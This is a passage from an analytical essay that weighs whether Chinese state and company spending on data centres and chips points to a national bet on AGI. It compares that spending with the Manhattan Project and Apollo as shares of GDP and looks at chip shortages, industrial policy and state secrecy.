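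Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and other bodies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Under the plan, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that on 31 July an NDRC spokesperson gave a figure twice as large, 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment from 2026 to 2030, but said it would come mainly from enterprises.

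Ma (2026), in *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*, reported that the industry ministry published a plan in September for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, including 5G networks, by 2030. That is less than the NDRC's figure for computing alone, so the two agencies must be counting differently. Bloomberg's 2 trillion yuan may be part of the NDRC's 4 trillion, so adding the estimates would be a mistake.

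The NDRC had an ordinary economic reason to want this construction. It presented computing as one of six networks, along with water, electricity, telecommunications, logistics and underground pipes, that would raise domestic demand and steady economic growth. It expects the pipes, which carry gas, water and heat, to receive about 5 trillion yuan, a quarter more than computing. A government that thought AGI was close would still need to repair its pipes, but it would be less likely to put them in the same package as computing.

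Other state funding is older or covers much more than AI. The figures below for the chip fund, the Bank of China and the research megaproject come from ChinaTalk. The NDRC announced the venture fund in March 2025.

| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third round | $47 billion | China's own chip industry |
| State venture fund | Nearly 1 trillion yuan that the government hopes to attract over 20 years | Young companies in AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields |
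| Bank of China programme | 1 trillion yuan over five years | Loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing for AI, robots, new materials and biomanufacturing |
| National AI megaproject, from the 2017 plan | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |

The state divided the megaproject into pieces worth perhaps several million dollars each, although it sounds the most like a moonshot. It began long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what leaders expect now.

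Some of the Bank of China's money could reach laboratories that want to build AGI. The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory helped launch the programme, and the bank's chairman named computing centres in the eight hubs as a priority. But a bank needs its loans to be repaid, so it will tend to prefer projects that already have customers.

The same is true of state lending more widely. Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Loans to small and medium technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. That total covers technology firms of every kind, most of which probably have nothing to do with AGI.

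In March 2025, several state-led funds also invested directly in Zhipu, a company with AGI as its goal. ChinaTalk thought the sums were of the same order as Zhipu's earlier funding, which included $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent. By comparison, Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI.

### What the companies are spending

Alibaba promised in early 2025 to invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, and it has since invested faster than that. Its capital spending, most of it on computing, was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third (饶, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, 2026). Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, 2026).

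ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes less. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that in May 2026 the company was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double the 2025 figure. Reports collected in 丁 (2026), *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, say its AI spending might reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good.

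American companies spend far more. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $20 billion in the same quarter, less than a tenth as much. If ByteDance spends $70 billion evenly over the year, the three Chinese companies' total is about $37 billion a quarter, or 18 per cent of the American total. The four American companies expect to spend more in 2026 than the NDRC expects China to invest in its computing network in five years.

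Still, the gap between individual companies has narrowed. ByteDance's $70 billion would be close to what Amazon ($77.8 billion) and Microsoft ($75.6 billion) spent in 2024, by ChinaTalk's figures.

These totals are not evidence of what Xi expects, because the companies can make and fund these investments without a decision by the Politburo. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has said that his company's ultimate goal is AGI, which he thinks could do more than 80 per cent of what people can do. He also tells investors that AI computing should pay for itself within three years, which it can do by serving carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms that want AI now. ByteDance can draw on about $50 billion of profit from 2025, and in September it was close to securing a $29.6 billion loan coordinated by Citigroup and JPMorgan.

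Beijing does influence which chips the companies buy. Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that ByteDance was giving Chinese AI chips a larger share of its budget, partly because the government wanted it to. That is good evidence that the leaders want a domestic chip industry.

### How does it compare with the Manhattan Project?

People who want a Western government to race for AGI often call for a new Manhattan Project, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. One way to test whether China already has one is to compare spending on each effort as a share of GDP. According to budget figures compiled by Deborah Stine of the Congressional Research Service, spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at $939 million in 1944, when American GDP was about $224 billion. Spending on Apollo, the programme that landed people on the Moon, peaked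 at $2.97 billion in 1966, when GDP was about $813 billion.

For China, the best starting point is Bloomberg's figure of 2 trillion yuan over five years, because state firms would run most of the data centres. If the government spreads the money evenly, and GDP stays at its 2025 level of about 140 trillion yuan, the yearly share is

$$\frac{2 \text{ trillion} \div 5}{140 \text{ trillion}} = \frac{0.4}{140} \approx 0.29\%$$

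A broader count would include the chip fund, worth roughly 340 billion yuan, and the Bank of China programme, again spread over five years.

| Programme | Spending per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.42% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $2.97 billion | 0.37% |
| China, draft data-centre plan | 400 billion yuan | 0.29% |
| China, with the chip fund and Bank of China programme | About 670 billion yuan | 0.48% |
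| China, all investment the NDRC expects in computing | 800 billion yuan | 0.57% |

These assumptions bias the comparison in both directions. Economic growth would lower China's shares a little. The broader count may include some money twice, since the Bank of China could lend to the same data centres, and loans are not spending in the same sense as a weapons budget. State telecoms companies also sell computing to customers, so part of their investment is ordinary business. On the other hand, the American figures are for peak years, while the Chinese ones are averages. Averaged over its five years, the Manhattan Project cost only about 0.2 per cent of GDP.

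So China's state-backed spending is roughly the same size as the two American programmes. But China's money will pay for all kinds of computing, whereas the Manhattan Project's all went towards the bomb. If a tenth of the data-centre plan went to training frontier models, that spending would be about 0.03 per cent of GDP, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. The tenth is a guess, and there is no published figure for the real proportion.

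Even if all the money were for AI, its size would be a misleading test of whether the state is betting on AGI. The four American companies are spending the equivalent of more than 2 per cent of American GDP in 2026 without a government crash programme. That is about five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, although some of the money goes to warehouses and to data centres abroad.

### Idle machines and Xi's question

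China has some idle computing capacity, which a state that expected AGI soon would accept. But Kendra Schaefer explains in DigiChina's collection that this happened because local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets for digital development, often without considering whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. State firms and public offices made the problem worse by keeping their own small installations instead of renting from large cloud companies.

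This idle capacity does not suggest a bet on AGI, because officials scattered the machines and were not trying to train frontier models. The central government has also been trying to reduce the waste. Schaefer reads the Five-Year Plan's call for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure as an attempt to regain control over where data centres are built. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reports that a February 2026 meeting on AI in state-owned firms called for more "effective investment" in computing power. Ding Xuexiang had said earlier that China would not "blindly follow trends" in AI.

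The industry ministry's September plan seems to be weak evidence of a bet on AGI, even though one of its tasks, in the English report, is to build information infrastructure with "moderate overcapacity". The Chinese was probably 适度超前, a stock phrase that means building somewhat ahead of demand, and officials have long used it for roads and power lines as well. The phrase allows for some idle machines, but hardly for the reckless building that an imminent AGI might justify.

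Xi made his best-known comment on the subject at the Central Urban Work Conference, held on 14 and 15 July 2025 (Xinhua, *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development*, 2025). He complained that new projects were always the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (translated in Bloomberg, *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke*, 2025). The *People's Daily* put his words on its front page that Thursday.

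Chinascope, a newsletter that translates Chinese media, gives almost the same wording. In both versions Xi asks a question and doesn't order anyone to stop. He also asked about *every* province, so he may have been happy for a few of them to specialise in AI.

The remark is weaker evidence against a bet on AGI than it first appears, because a leader who wanted to gather the country's chips in one place would also have had good reason to tell most provinces to stop buying them. But Xi mentioned electric cars in the same sentence, and Bloomberg connected the rebuke with falling prices and trade disputes, which are problems caused by too many factories making the same thing. A year later the government was still building a network with platforms in all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions, so even if Xi did want the chips in one place, his officials have not put them there.

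Provinces have their own reasons to duplicate one another's projects. Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media, reports that in 2025 Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to carry out central instructions on AI. Zhejiang's Party secretary promised to build a "new computing power system". An official who wants promotion can hardly ignore a technology that Xi has called strategic, so enthusiasm at the top can lead provinces to build scattered data centres that central leaders did not ask for.

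### What chip shortages hide

Chinese leaders might want a crash programme but lack the chips for it. At first sight, the country's total computing capacity suggests they have enough. Xinhua puts China's "intelligent computing capacity" in June 2026 at 2,185 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second), up 177 per cent in a year.

An Nvidia H100, the standard American AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about a quadrillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A cluster of 100,000 provides about 100 EFLOPS. If the Chinese figure uses the same precision, the country's total computing power equals about 22 such clusters. American companies were already building clusters of that size when ChinaTalk held its debate in early 2025, and have built larger ones since.

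This calculation only partly supports the Skeptic. The national total includes old chips, weak chips and chips from rival makers that work badly together, and most of them are in use for other work. Moving them to one site would not turn them into 22 modern clusters. The national platform can send work to underused data centres, which Schaefer sees as a way to get more out of scarce hardware. That helps with many small jobs but not much with a single enormous training run.

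Companies' spending is also a poor measure of their ambitions when they cannot buy what they want. Tencent's president said in November 2026 that restrictions had reduced the advanced computing available to Chinese companies, and that this might delay Tencent's next model. Wu told analysts that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building computing capacity because governments were changing their rules on computing. Lower targets would not necessarily mean that Alibaba had lost faith in AGI.

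Rising prices distort the figures in the opposite direction. Alibaba said its spending rose partly because chip components cost more, so some of the increase bought no extra computing.

The chip shortage may soon be a weaker explanation for how the state spends on computing. An Alibaba manager told analysts that the company's own chips could fully support training very large models from the first quarter of 2027, according to the financial site CFi.CN. Both Alibaba and Tencent expect supplies of Chinese chips to grow quickly after that. If the state still spreads its computing over dozens of sites when good chips are plentiful, that will be stronger evidence that the leaders don't expect AGI soon.

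The official target for 2030 suggests that planners are not in a great hurry to add computing capacity. The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS by then, about four and a half times the capacity of June 2026. That requires growth of around 40 per cent a year, well below the 177 per cent of the past year. But ministries like to set targets they can beat, and this may be one of them. The planners may also have assumed that chips would stay scarce.

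### Industrial and military reasons

Much of the spending would make sense even if China's leaders did not expect AGI, because it also supports Chinese hardware makers. According to Capacity, a trade publication on telecoms and data centres, the draft data-centre plan relies on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in DigiChina's collection, lists other measures that favour Chinese hardware. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese AI processors.

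These measures create customers for Chinese chipmakers, which is a standard aim of industrial policy. They would also suit a leader who expected AGI in ten years and did not want to depend on American chips when it came. They fit less well with an expectation of AGI in two or three years, because developers lose time when they move to less mature chips. But American export controls leave developers little choice.

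Military needs make the figures still harder to interpret. Armed forces use powerful computers to simulate weapons, break codes, sort satellite pictures and guide drones, and the chip fund supports factories that could supply chips for all of these uses. China does not publish a breakdown of military spending on AI. An outsider who discovered a secret order for 50,000 processors would not know whether they were for AGI or for tracking submarines.

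### How much could Beijing hide?

Secrecy has not tightened in the open part of the system the way one would expect before a breakthrough. Xinhua boasts that more foreign developers are training their models in China, and describes "token exports", the sale of AI services to foreign customers, as a new kind of trade. A government that expected AGI soon and was short of chips would have reason to keep that computing power for itself.

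A secret programme could exist alongside all this. One cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips would cost a few billion dollars and draw perhaps 150 megawatts. It would add less than 5 per cent to China's total computing power. Officials could build it in Inner Mongolia among dozens of ordinary data centres and list it in the accounts of a state telecoms company. Satellite images would show a large building with cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside were doing. The hardest part would be getting the chips, which foreign governments and suppliers try to track.

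Hiding something on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be much harder. At 0.4 per cent of GDP it would cost about 560 billion yuan, or over $80 billion, a year, more than the $70 billion of capital spending that ByteDance was discussing for 2026. It would take so many advanced chips that Alibaba and Tencent would run short, and both have to explain their results to investors every quarter. They did report shortages in 2026, but export controls are enough to explain them. Researchers would also have to stop publishing and attending conferences, which could give foreign analysts a clue, as China's search for uranium did with its bomb.

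The Manhattan Project stayed largely secret while employing more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. But it took place in wartime, before satellites, and its managers did not have to buy their most important equipment from a closely watched global industry.

China's leaders may not need a secret programme. If they expected AGI, they could let ByteDance and Alibaba pay for the clusters and take control of them when they needed them. The Party has enough power over Chinese companies to do that quickly, and until it did, the spending would not appear in the state budget.
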